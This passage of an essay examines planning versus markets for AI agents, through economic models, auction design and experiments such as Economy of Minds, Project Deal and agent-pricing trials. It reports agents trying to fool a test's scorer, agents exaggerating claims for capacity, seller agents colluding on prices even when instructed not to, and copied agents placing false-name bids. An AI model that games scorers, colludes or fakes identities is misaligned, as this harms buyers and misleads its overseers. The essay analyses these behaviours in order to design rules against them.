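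Coase also asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, answers with an argument from the economist Murray Rothbard, who extended Mises's argument to companies. A carmaker that makes its own steel can compare the cost with the market price and see whether the steelworks is worth keeping. If it bought every steelworks in the world, there would be no market price to compare with. Rothbard thought that each time a firm bought up a whole market like this, it would have to guess about more of its business, and that a firm that owned everything couldn't work out whether any part of it was worth keeping.

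Davidson, of RMIT University, illustrates the need for outside information with General Motors. The company had centralised many decisions by 1924, but a downturn that year revealed that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, quickly set up a system of dealer reports and hired an outside firm to count new registrations. The example supports Davidson less than he suggests, because General Motors lacked data, and a modern carmaker can get sales figures every minute. Rothbard's point about missing prices is harder to answer with better reporting.

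### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful argument that AI favours central control in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They accept Hayek's reasoning for his own time, but argue that it depended on two facts that AI is changing: local knowledge was hard to transfer, and nobody could process much of it.

Slides that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented under the same title contain a short version of the model with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. With a café as the example, it works as follows:

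1. There are two assets, the café and knowledge of what its customers like. Neither has any value without the other.
2. The entrepreneur and headquarters each decide how much effort to put in. No contract can specify this effort.
3. They then divide the proceeds. A party that could earn more alone gets a larger share, so owning useful assets gives it a reason to work harder.
4. If the knowledge exists only in the entrepreneur's head, headquarters could do nothing with the café alone. Owning it would not make headquarters work harder, but losing it would make the entrepreneur work less. The entrepreneur should own it.
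5. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own both assets. The best owner is then whichever party's extra effort adds more.

The full model has two managers and a headquarters, and adds a gain from coordination. When headquarters directs both cafés together, a manager's effort becomes λ times as productive. Without headquarters, the manager could get a share α of what that effort is worth uncoordinated.

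A bargaining rule called the Shapley value divides the proceeds. It imagines the parties joining one at a time and pays each the average of what it adds over all possible orders. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, and joins headquarters while the other manager is still absent in one-sixth of them. Managers therefore have more reason to work under central ownership when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

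Headquarters always works at least as hard when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. With α at 0.2, the condition is that coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

The last step adds limited attention. If there are *N* managers and headquarters can process only *K* of their cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

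For 100 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed 1.2 if headquarters can process all of them, 2.4 if it can process half, and 12 if it can process ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* through longer contexts, cheaper processing and better retrieval of stored facts. They also expect it to make more knowledge transferable by digitising records, learning skills from recordings of people at work and finding patterns that people had missed. Patel gives Tesla as an existing example. Its cars collect driving data, the company processes the data centrally, and every car gets the improved software.

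### What the model leaves open

The model includes the α term because people work harder when they own what they work with. If agents have one owner and their effort doesn't depend on what they could earn elsewhere, α drops out and the condition becomes λ > *N*/*K*. This is a version of Erdil's point that planners of AI workers may not need markets to provide incentives.

The ratio also captures Besiroglu's objection about growing complexity. AI raises *K*, but a larger population of agents has more activities to coordinate, which raises *N*. If both grow a thousandfold, the condition is no easier to meet. In the interview with Patel, Erdil warned against counting only the changes that favour the planner. If the number of activities grew as fast as the capacity to run agents, a planner's capacity would have to grow 4.6-fold a year to keep up.

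Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines could multiply the contingencies planners have to consider, and that some decisions must stay local because signals take time to travel, for example in high-speed trading or on Mars. They still expect far more centralisation overall if processing and communication improve by orders of magnitude. Their conclusion would follow if *K* grows faster than *N*, but nobody has measured both.

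The model also assumes that coordinating any two cafés is equally valuable, which its inventors call a strong assumption. If most of the gain comes from coordinating cafés in the same city, a regional office could get nearly all of it. Similarly, if agents mostly affect others in their own team, a coordinator for each team could get nearly all of the gain.

Central ownership also does not mean planning without prices. The model is about who should own the assets. A headquarters that owns everything could still charge its managers for flour and ovens and let them choose how much to use, much as Lange's board would have done.

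Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. Across American retail, the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

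These cases show that information technology can move decisions from shops to headquarters, although retail concentration has other causes too. None of them shows a firm operating without a market. Walmart learned what customers wanted by tracking what they bought at its prices, and it negotiated with suppliers that could sell elsewhere. In Mises's terms, Walmart resembled a state-run firm in a market economy more than a planned economy.

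### Knowledge that nobody has yet

*AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, argues that better data collection doesn't address the main problem. In one of its examples, a bank manager senses that a borrower is in trouble from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues. A model trained on recordings would have only the information that somebody had decided to record.

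That argument has a poor record. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, yet self-driving cars now perform very well. The Cosmos Institute concedes this but argues that driving is simpler than reading people's intentions. That may be true, but then the difference is one of degree, and a planner that predicts defaults as well as the bank manager doesn't have to understand borrowers as she does.

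Davidson makes a related argument about preferences, taken from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people couldn't say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they were thirsty after a five-mile walk and saw one for $1.49. Their valuation comes from having to choose, so a planner can't collect it beforehand. Similarly, an agent repairing a shop may not know what a fifth hour is worth until it has used four. At a price of $17 an hour, it only has to judge whether the next hour is worth more than that.

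Davidson's wider case against AI planners is weaker now than it was in 2024. He cited 2023 research to claim that language models can't generalise beyond their training data, and argued that such systems are only backward-looking. A system that can produce a new proof about fluid motion isn't confined to the past in the way he supposed. He also wrote that machines are not opportunistic, so delegating to them should not create a principal-agent problem. The agents that spent days in July 2026 trying to fool their test's scorer are evidence against that, and a planner that relied on reports from such agents might still need Hayek's inspectors.

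The Cosmos Institute's better argument is that some demand can't be discovered until a product exists. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The demand arose partly because the product existed, so no planner could have found it in data from before the launch.

But Sony was a hierarchy, and its co-founder, Akio Morita, pushed the Walkman through against the objections of the rest of the company. An AI planner could also take risks on unlikely products, and could probably try more of them than Sony did. The market added a test, because customers had to pay for the product, and it allowed many firms to make separate bets.

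A good but strange idea is more likely to find a backer when many firms judge it independently. If it has a 5% chance of persuading any one firm, it has a 64% chance of persuading at least one of 20, compared with 5% for a single planner. Much of this advantage would disappear if all 20 firms relied on the same model, or if a planner divided its budget among 20 copies of itself, because copies tend to share blind spots. A planner could recover some of the advantage by reserving money for projects that it expects to fail.

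### When one owner needs prices

Having many agents doesn't by itself make prices necessary for allocating a single resource. If 10,000 agents each sent a planner 19 values, the planner would have 190,000 numbers to sort, which ordinary software does in less than a second. A billion agents would send 19 billion numbers, which a data centre could still manage. The planner has trouble when the values are unknown in advance, go out of date quickly or depend on combinations of many resources.

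It also has trouble when agents exaggerate. An agent trained to finish its own task has a reason to call that task urgent, and the job-queue experiment suggests that agents of one company will compete hard for capacity. If each agent has a limited budget, exaggerating today leaves it with less to spend tomorrow. That is a reason to consider prices, but the company may not need them, since it could instead check the claims or train its agents to be candid.

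Taken together, the theory suggests different methods for different situations inside one company:

| Situation | Method that fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One job whose parts depend on one another | A planner assigns the work | It designed the parts and knows how they fit |
| A few agents, or more capacity than they need | A limit on what each can take | The gain from better allocation is small |
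| Thousands of separate jobs that share chips, with needs that change by the hour | An internal price and budgets | Each agent knows its own needs best, and hours are interchangeable |
| One very large training run | A direct decision between whole plans | Half the chips might produce a model worth much less than half as much |

Only the case in the third row really needs prices, but it covers a growing part of what AI companies do, probably including much of the work on Anthropic's internal platform. Internal prices don't require real money or independent owners. The company can issue credits, adjust prices as Lange proposed or set them by auction, and overrule the result when it is plainly wrong.

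The company can also use outside prices. An AI developer that sells access to its models knows what customers will pay for computing time. If it has more customers than it can serve, every hour its own agents use is an hour it can't sell, so the outside price is a good first estimate of what an hour is worth. The developer would lose this guide only if it owned so much of the world's computing capacity that nobody else was left to trade with. It would then be Rothbard's one big firm, and would have to get its prices from its own agents' demand.

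Many shortages can be managed without a price. In the job-queue experiment, a rule allowing each agent one request a minute would have stopped most of the flood of requests, but it would not have shown which 117 jobs were most worth running.

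## Markets built for AI agents

A market can show which jobs are worth most only if it has a procedure for collecting offers, choosing a winner and deciding who pays what. Computer scientists were designing such procedures for software by 1980, long before programs could bargain in words, and many current proposals for AI agents build on their work.

### Announcing a task and taking bids

Reid Smith published the contract net in 1980. He designed it for networks of computers in which no machine knew which others were free. Suppose an agent that is building a web shop needs another agent to test the payment page for security flaws:

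1. The first agent, the manager, announces the task to the others. It describes the work, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Agents with time to spare compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract.
4. The winner does the work. It can also divide the job and announce the parts itself, which makes it a manager in turn.
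5. The winner reports the result to the manager.

Bids in Smith's contract net contained no prices. In his main example, a sensor network for tracking vehicles, a bid listed the bidder's position and equipment. The contract net is therefore as much a hierarchy as a market, but the hierarchy lasts for only one job, and an agent can manage one job while working on another.

This is enough when one owner runs all the agents and they describe themselves honestly. An agent with a different owner would have no reason to work for a stranger, and might claim skills it doesn't have. Prices deal with the first problem. According to *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026), later research established that auctions and prices work well for allocating tasks among robots and software agents.

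### Programs that pay for computing time

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a full market inside the computer in 1988. They called it "agoric" computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Every program would have money, which comes in the first place from the people who use the system, and would pay for whatever it used:

- Processor time goes to the highest bidder, and a bid can rise the longer a program waits. A background job that starts at nothing and adds a tenth of a cent each second outbids a new five-cent job after a little over 50 seconds. Cheap jobs have to wait, but they do run.
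- Storage costs rent. A program that holds data can charge the programs that rely on it, and the system evicts data that nobody pays to keep.
- Programs sell one another services at prices they set themselves, and can subcontract parts of the work.

The design also needs a form of property rights. If a program could read or change another program's contents without permission, it could take what it would otherwise have to buy.

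This kind of bidding would have suited Anthropic's flooded job queue, because an agent gains nothing by repeating a bid. But which jobs ran would still have depended on the budgets someone gave the agents.

### The second-price auction

A bidder that has to pay what it bids will try to bid less than the item is worth to it, so it has to guess what its rivals will bid. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction that removes the need to guess, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three agents bid $10, $7 and $4 for an hour of computing time, the first agent wins and pays $7.

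If the hour really is worth $10 to the winner, it gains $3. No other bid could have gained it more. A bid of $8 would still win at a price of $7, and a bid of $6 would lose the hour and the $3 gain. The second agent, which values the hour at $7, could win only by bidding more than $10, and would then pay $3 more than the hour is worth to it.

Let *v* be what the item is worth to a bidder and *p* the highest bid anyone else makes. If the bidder wins, it pays *p* and gains *v* − *p*; if it loses, it gains nothing. A bid of exactly *v* wins when winning would bring a gain and loses when winning would bring a loss. Bidding *v* is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do, and an agent doesn't need to use any computing power to guess their bids.

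Vickrey's idea also works for several identical items. In the earlier example of ten computing hours, agent A did better by pretending to want three hours instead of four. Under Vickrey's rule, A pays the value the others lose because it takes part. Without A, the other two agents would have used its four hours for jobs worth $16, $14, $12 and $9, so A pays $51 for hours worth $140 and gains $89. If it pretends to want only three, it pays $35 for hours worth $120 and gains $85, so it no longer benefits from lying.

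Under this rule, A pays $12.75 an hour, B $9.75 and C $14, which C may find hard to accept. The seller also needs each agent's whole list of values to work out the payments, which a single posted price avoids. And the argument for bidding honestly assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them, can afford to pay that much, trust the seller not to invent a bid of $9.99, and don't collude.

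### How Economy of Minds works

In most of these designs, the programmer decides how each agent bids. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market at Harvard and MIT in which bankruptcy does most of that work. All the agents run on one language model, whose weights never change, and differ only in their prompts. Each has a condition for waking up, instructions for what to do, a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. On a mathematics problem, the market runs as follows:

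1. Every agent reads the current state of the work and decides whether its condition is met. A verifier, for example, might wake when there is a new step to check.
2. Among the agents that have woken, the one with the highest bid wins the right to act.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The first winner of the episode pays the "house".
4. The winner acts, and the next auction begins.
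5. At the end, the last agent to act receives a reward that depends on how well the task went.

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5, a verifier bids 6, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and gets 5 from the executor, a gain of 3. The executor pays 5 and gets 6, and the verifier pays 6 and gets 10. The single reward at the end thus reaches all three agents without anyone judging their contributions separately. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses the 6 it paid.

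Agents also pay rent from time to time, so those that never do anything useful run out of money as well. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds new ones, which are either copies of the richest agent with a small change to the prompt or corrected versions of agents that failed. A new agent bids slightly more than the highest bidder among the agents it first competes with, so it is sure to get one turn. Its bid never changes after that.

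Selection then pushes the bids towards what a turn is worth. An agent that bids too much goes bankrupt. One that bids too little makes a profit, so the system tends to copy it, and the copies enter with higher bids and take over its turns. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid *β* ends up in the range

*V* − *ε* ≤ *β* ≤ *V*

where *V* is what the best available agent can expect to receive for acting and *ε* is the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids the others. The proof assumes that the expected payments stay the same over time and that good newcomers keep arriving.

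However, the bids are fixed, so they don't depend on the quality of the work so far. In the example, the executor pays the planner 5 whether the plan is good or bad, as long as the same executor wakes up. A bad plan can lower the planner's income only if it wakes different agents or eventually bankrupts the ones that follow. Qi and colleagues call fixed bids a coarse approximation, but found that they worked better than the alternatives they tried, including letting the language model set the bids.

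*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), Harvard's own account, describes the agents as judging how well suited they are and bidding accordingly. In the published version, they choose only whether to wake up, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents bid honestly, the problem Vickrey's auction addresses.

### What Economy of Minds achieved

The researchers trained these societies on practice tasks, froze them, and tested them on five kinds of problem. Most of the agents were limited in some way. On the mathematics problems, each could write only 64 to 256 tokens per turn, and in financial research each could use only one of the four tools.

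| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent, 15.9% for the society before training |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% | 44.3% for one unrestricted agent, 4.2% before training |
| Questions about company filings | 60% | 45% for one agent with all the tools, 50% for agents that debate, 50% for agents that improve by sharing experience |
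| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% on average, 20% at best | 1.8% on average and 5% at best for agents that share experience |
| Chip design (energy use multiplied by delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one agent on the same model, 80.2 for a specialised design program |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930 for a single agent that evolves its code, 999 for the best of many tries by a team without a market |

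The 57.0% score in mathematics comes from the best run with Llama. The average run scored 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each. The lead over debating agents in finance is therefore two questions, and in science the best run got four questions right and its rival got one.

The two engineering tasks provide better evidence. On the cloud problem, the market's average cost was 28% lower than the code-evolving agent's, after 30 rounds of work instead of 300. In chip design, the market beat the specialised program by a wide margin, but the single agent by only 9%. Neither comparison holds computing power constant. John reports that the researchers still plan to compare, on equal budgets, a stronger model, one model with more computation, and a larger group of agents.

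It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the auction. On the finance test, the full system averaged 52.5%, and it still averaged 48.0% without auctions. The average fell to 33.5% when the researchers stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped correcting failed ones. Most of the improvement seems to have come from rewriting prompts based on experience. The payments help with that by indicating which agents to copy, but a manager that assigned credit in another way might do the same.

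The market did produce specialists. In one science run, nine of the eleven successful episodes relied on descendants of a single executor. Its instructions grew from four general points into eight checks, such as making sure there were enough equations to determine the unknowns. When Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four tools to the finance market, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single agent, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents.

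### Google DeepMind's proposals for an agent economy

The agents in Economy of Minds all have the same owner and work on the same task. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, consider agents that work for different people. The researchers expect a vast agent economy, closely connected to the human one, to emerge by accident, and propose designing it deliberately instead.

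Tomašev and colleagues would start by partly separating the agent economy from the human one. Agents would trade in their own currency, and people would oversee its exchange for ordinary money. A crash among agents would then be less likely to spread the way one did in 2010, when automated traders apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Tomašev and colleagues accept that complete separation would make the agent economy useless, since agents have to book real hotels and buy real goods. They also point out that no single company or government controls how separate it is. Each firm that lets its agents spend ordinary money weakens the boundary slightly.

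Inside the boundary, every user would receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal means bidding for everything there was to own. The result counts as fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money than their own. People can spend their budget on unusual needs, and nobody gets more of everything because they started out rich.

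Equal budgets depend on keeping agent currency separate from dollars. If people can freely buy agent currency with dollars, those with more money can give their agents larger budgets. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that a more capable agent may get more out of the same budget. People who don't have an agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to have their preferences counted.

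Personal assistants could also use the currency to settle conflicts. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same holiday flat for the same week, and it is worth 20 credits to Ana and 60 to Ben. If Ben's assistant pays Ana's 40 credits to withdraw, both people are better off, and Ana's assistant can spend the credits on something she cares about more. The assistants would need to know how much their users value each wish, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that users might have to approve the higher bids.

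Their last proposal is to design a whole market around a public goal, such as reducing plastic pollution. A public body would choose the goal and pay for progress towards it, which agents would compete to provide. Payment would pass back along the chain of contributing agents, much as it does in Economy of Minds. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has proposed "missions" of this kind for human economies. Tomašev and colleagues admit that many of these missions have yet to show results, and they list criticisms, including that governments pick winners and that progress on one goal can cause harm elsewhere. They conjecture that agents may be easier to steer than people.

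### A town where the money stopped moving

An economy of agents can fail to pass on information even when every payment goes through. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and traded. Some owned businesses and could change prices and wages. The simulation tracked every rupee.

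The researchers compared two-week simulations in which tourists arrived at different rates. In the busiest runs, 12 times as many tourists arrived as in the quietest. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance, so they equalled 90% of business revenue in the quietest runs but 20% in the busiest. In both cases, owners changed the prices of only about a dozen of the 3,981 menu items.

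Hayek's account of prices assumes that someone changes them when conditions change. The agents had a tool for setting prices, but they used it only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run.

The researchers concede that they designed the simulation's menus to be partly rigid. Real cafés seldom reprint their menus within two weeks, so that part of the result isn't very surprising. The researchers did not test whether a line in the prompt reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the outcome.

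A second experiment suggests that the menus don't explain everything. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents picked at random. By the end of the two weeks, the agents had spent only 3% to 4% of the money by two different measures, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

Taking away the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though only six pairs of runs tested this. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, lowered the typical agent's wealth by 23% and changed all the other outcomes the researchers compared. The frozen prices may therefore reflect how one mid-sized model behaves more than how agent markets work in general.

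### Ordering from 300 restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's simulation, tested whether agents can find good deals. Each of 100 customers had an assistant, and 300 other agents represented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish from a place with live music and outdoor seating. The assistant searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid.

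A customer's gain was the value of the meal minus its price, and the researchers set the value of a suitable meal at twice the average price. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable meal at $18 gains the customer $22. A $15 meal from a restaurant without the live music counts as worthless and loses the customer $15, so an assistant that looks only at prices will do badly.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total when the system gave each assistant the three best matches. The assistants did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the stronger models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Talking to the restaurants let the assistants find out about amenities that the menus didn't show.

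When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few restaurants, however many the search returned. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A restaurant in such a market would therefore gain more by spending money on faster replies than on better food.

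These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing. Even a much smaller bias towards early offers would matter in a real market, because businesses would soon learn to exploit it.

### A real market among Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had a single AI shopkeeper sell things to staff, and it lost money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acted for both buyers and sellers of real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded on the company's messaging system without checking back with the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

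Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, a coin toss decided whether an employee's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 or on Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median item cost $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when the seller's agent ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

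The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models, and rated the deals equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect.

Everyone in the trial had the same budget, but those with the weaker agent still got worse deals. Google DeepMind's proposal for equal budgets would therefore also need agents of similar quality, or rules that leave less room for bargaining skill. In a second-price auction, for example, a cleverer agent can't outmanoeuvre one that simply bids what the item is worth, though working out that value may still take skill.

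The trial shows that agents can complete everyday trades between willing colleagues, though one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic reported no comparison with employees trading for themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether agents find the best trades.

### What a market can't supply for itself

In every one of these designs, people supplied the budget, the goal and the means of judging success:

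| Market | Budget | Goal | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of Minds | Starting money and rewards from the researchers | Test problems | Test scores, a hardware simulator, a calculated cost |
| Magentic Marketplace | A value for each order, set by the researchers | The customer's written request | A check for the right dishes and amenities |
| Project Deal | $100 per employee | An interview | The employees, who collected the goods |
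| A market for a public goal | Public money | A political decision | Automatic checks, where the goal allows them |

Budgets determine whose wishes count in a market, but when an agent can copy itself, it is unclear who should get a budget. Gurney shows that much depends on the rules for copies. He simulated 16 agents and 16 exact copies of their planning skill serving eight customers with 64 tasks, under three sets of rules. In the first, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and earned its own pay. In the second, the original owner licensed the skill and collected the pay, while temporary workers without accounts did the tasks. In the third, a copy inherited its original's commitments, and all members of a family shared responsibility for a task.

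The agents did the same work in all three cases, but the first and third had 40 participants and the second had 24. A scheme that gave every participant an equal budget would have paid out two-thirds more under the first rule than under the second. Google DeepMind's scheme avoids this by giving the budget to users instead of agents, but this requires making sure that each user is a real and separate person. Every task in Gurney's simulation succeeded, so the simulation can't show which rule works best when an agent fails to deliver.

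The judge is harder to provide than the budget. Economy of Minds used answer keys and simulators, but nothing comparable exists for the fantasy game that Anthropic's swarms built so badly. A market also makes poor judging more harmful. If an agent finds a way to fool the scorer, it earns the reward, grows rich and becomes the parent of new agents, so the system would breed more agents like the one that spent days in July 2026 trying to trick its test. No auction rule prevents this, because an agent will bid what winning is worth to it, as Vickrey showed, and winning may be worth most to an agent that plans to cheat.

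These small trials support step four, that markets can do part of the directing under enforced rules. The agents traded, and in each trial the people who ran the market set the rules and the software applied them.

### From hundreds of agents to billions

Harvard's societies had 10 to 17 agents, the simulated town had 100, and Microsoft's market had 400. Some of their procedures would become impractical with far more agents. In Economy of Minds, every agent runs the language model at each step to decide whether to wake up, so choosing a single action takes 17 runs with 17 agents and would take a billion runs with a billion agents. If a contract net sent one 100-token announcement to a billion agents, they would read 100 billion tokens in total, close to the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents wrote in solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

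One remedy is to show each task to only a few suitable agents. Smith allowed for this in 1980, and search engines do the same. But in Microsoft's market, how well customers did depended largely on the quality of the search, and longer lists led to worse results. In a market of a billion agents, whoever ran the search would decide who could trade with whom, which would give them some of the power of a central planner.

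Short trials can also mislead. In the simulated town, the distribution of wealth would have looked fixed after two weeks, because the ranking of agents from richest to poorest had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between start and finish. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the single run that lasted 26 weeks.

Having more agents makes it harder for one of them to move the price. It could also help that they don't all have to trade in one market. A billion agents in groups of 400, the size of Microsoft's trial, would form 2.5 million markets. These might be largely separate, as people buying dinner in one city have little effect on restaurants in another. If they were truly separate, Microsoft's trial would be fairly good evidence about each of them.

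Agent markets would probably be less separate than that, because they would share computing power and many would run on the same few models. In the simulated town, a new model changed every outcome the researchers compared. If an AI company replaced the model behind half the world's agents, a large share of the 2.5 million markets could change on the same day and in the same direction. None of these trials included anything like that.

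## How agent markets fail, and the rules each failure calls for

The organizers of these trials chose the participants, few of whom had anything to gain by cheating. An open economy of agents would lack both protections. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that even voluntary trade depends on laws of property, contract and agency (when one person's deals bind another), and that those laws were written for people.

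### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in charge of competing shops. All of them paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

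Collusion without any agreement is called tacit collusion, and it rests on the threat of retaliation. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a round while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns $80 once, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $30 a round from then on. Let *δ* be what a dollar in the next round is worth to a seller today. Keeping the price high pays if

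50 ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 80 + 30*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

which holds when *δ* is at least 0.6. The sellers never have to exchange a message. They only have to see each other's prices and care enough about later rounds.

Pricing programs did this before language models did. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple programs that learn by trial and error (Q-learning) could settle on prices above the competitive level in laboratory markets. A study of German petrol stations found that pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

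*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such collusion breaks down. The AI sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and saw their own sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that value future profits | 22% |
| One that values future profits and one that looks only at the present | 10% |
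| Two, one of which sees less of its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three that value future profits | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The number of sellers matters in theory too. Suppose *n* sellers offer identical goods, an undercutter takes the whole market, and retaliation wipes out all profit. The sellers can then collude only if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.999 for a thousand. But experiments differ on how many sellers it takes to stop collusion. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by the older GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level, mainly because the leading firms cut their output, and Anthropic's games had up to eight sellers. Collusion also depends on the number of sellers in each market,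 not the total number of agents, so a billion agents would provide little protection to someone choosing between three local plumbers.

Keppo and colleagues' results suggest restricting what sellers know about one another and keeping their software different. Both remedies have drawbacks. A public board of prices helps sellers collude, but buyers' agents need it to compare offers. Keeping software different requires an authority that can object when competitors all adopt the same pricing system. Using models of different sizes isn't enough, because in the experiment the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Hadfield and Koh add that an AI company could profit from selling agents that are good at keeping prices high, so its customers may not want their software to differ from their competitors'.

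*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. It argues that tacit collusion is largely legal because people find it hard to sustain without talking, and talking leaves evidence, but agents can collude without talking. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1 agents colluded even when instructed not to, so neither the owner's instructions nor the agent's written reasoning would reliably prove intent.

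One objection is that pricing games leave out most of what makes real markets unpredictable. The paper replies that real markets also have steady customers and familiar competitors, which make collusion easier. Another objection is that companies may lawfully watch and follow a rival's prices, so banning agents from doing so would hold machines to a stricter standard. The paper replies that the law tolerates this in people only because it rarely works well. The first reply is weaker than the second, because a real market's complications could push prices either way.

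A certificate would also have to cover more than one agent. The same DeepSeek sellers raised prices by 3% to 36% depending on who else was in the market, so a test of one agent alone would show little. Instructions also affect collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to being told to avoid collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents colluded more stably once a program had tuned their prompts for profit, and that this carried over to new settings. An owner could therefore invalidate a certificate by rewriting a prompt, so the certifier would need the power to inspect agents in use and retest them after each change.

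### One bidder with several names

Vickrey's auction makes honest bidding the best strategy, but only if each bidder has one name, and an agent can easily copy itself or open a second account. Suppose two items are for sale under Vickrey's rule, which charges each winner the value that the others lose because it takes part. A rival bids $10 for the pair, and an agent that values the pair at $8 would lose by bidding honestly. If the agent instead uses two names and bids $9 for one item under each, it wins both items and pays $1 under each name, or $2 in total.

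1. If the second bidder is honest, the rival wins and pays $8.
2. If it instead poses as two bidders, one offering $9 for the first item and one offering $9 for the second, the two names together outbid the rival by $18 to $10.
3. Without the first name, the others could have had $10 of value (the rival's bid). With it, they get $9 (the second name's bid). The first name therefore pays $1, and by the same reasoning so does the second.
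4. The bidder gets a pair worth $8 to it for $2. The seller loses $6, and the items go to someone who values them less.

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the same example with larger numbers. The trick has some risk, because the two names would have paid $9.50 in total if a third bidder had offered $8.50 for the first item alone. But an agent that can vanish can also win an item under one name, never pay for it, and keep the item that another name won cheaply because of the first name's bid.

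A better auction can't fully solve this. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that no auction of several items can both always give them to those who value them most and leave nobody a reason to use false names. The numbers above are enough to show why:

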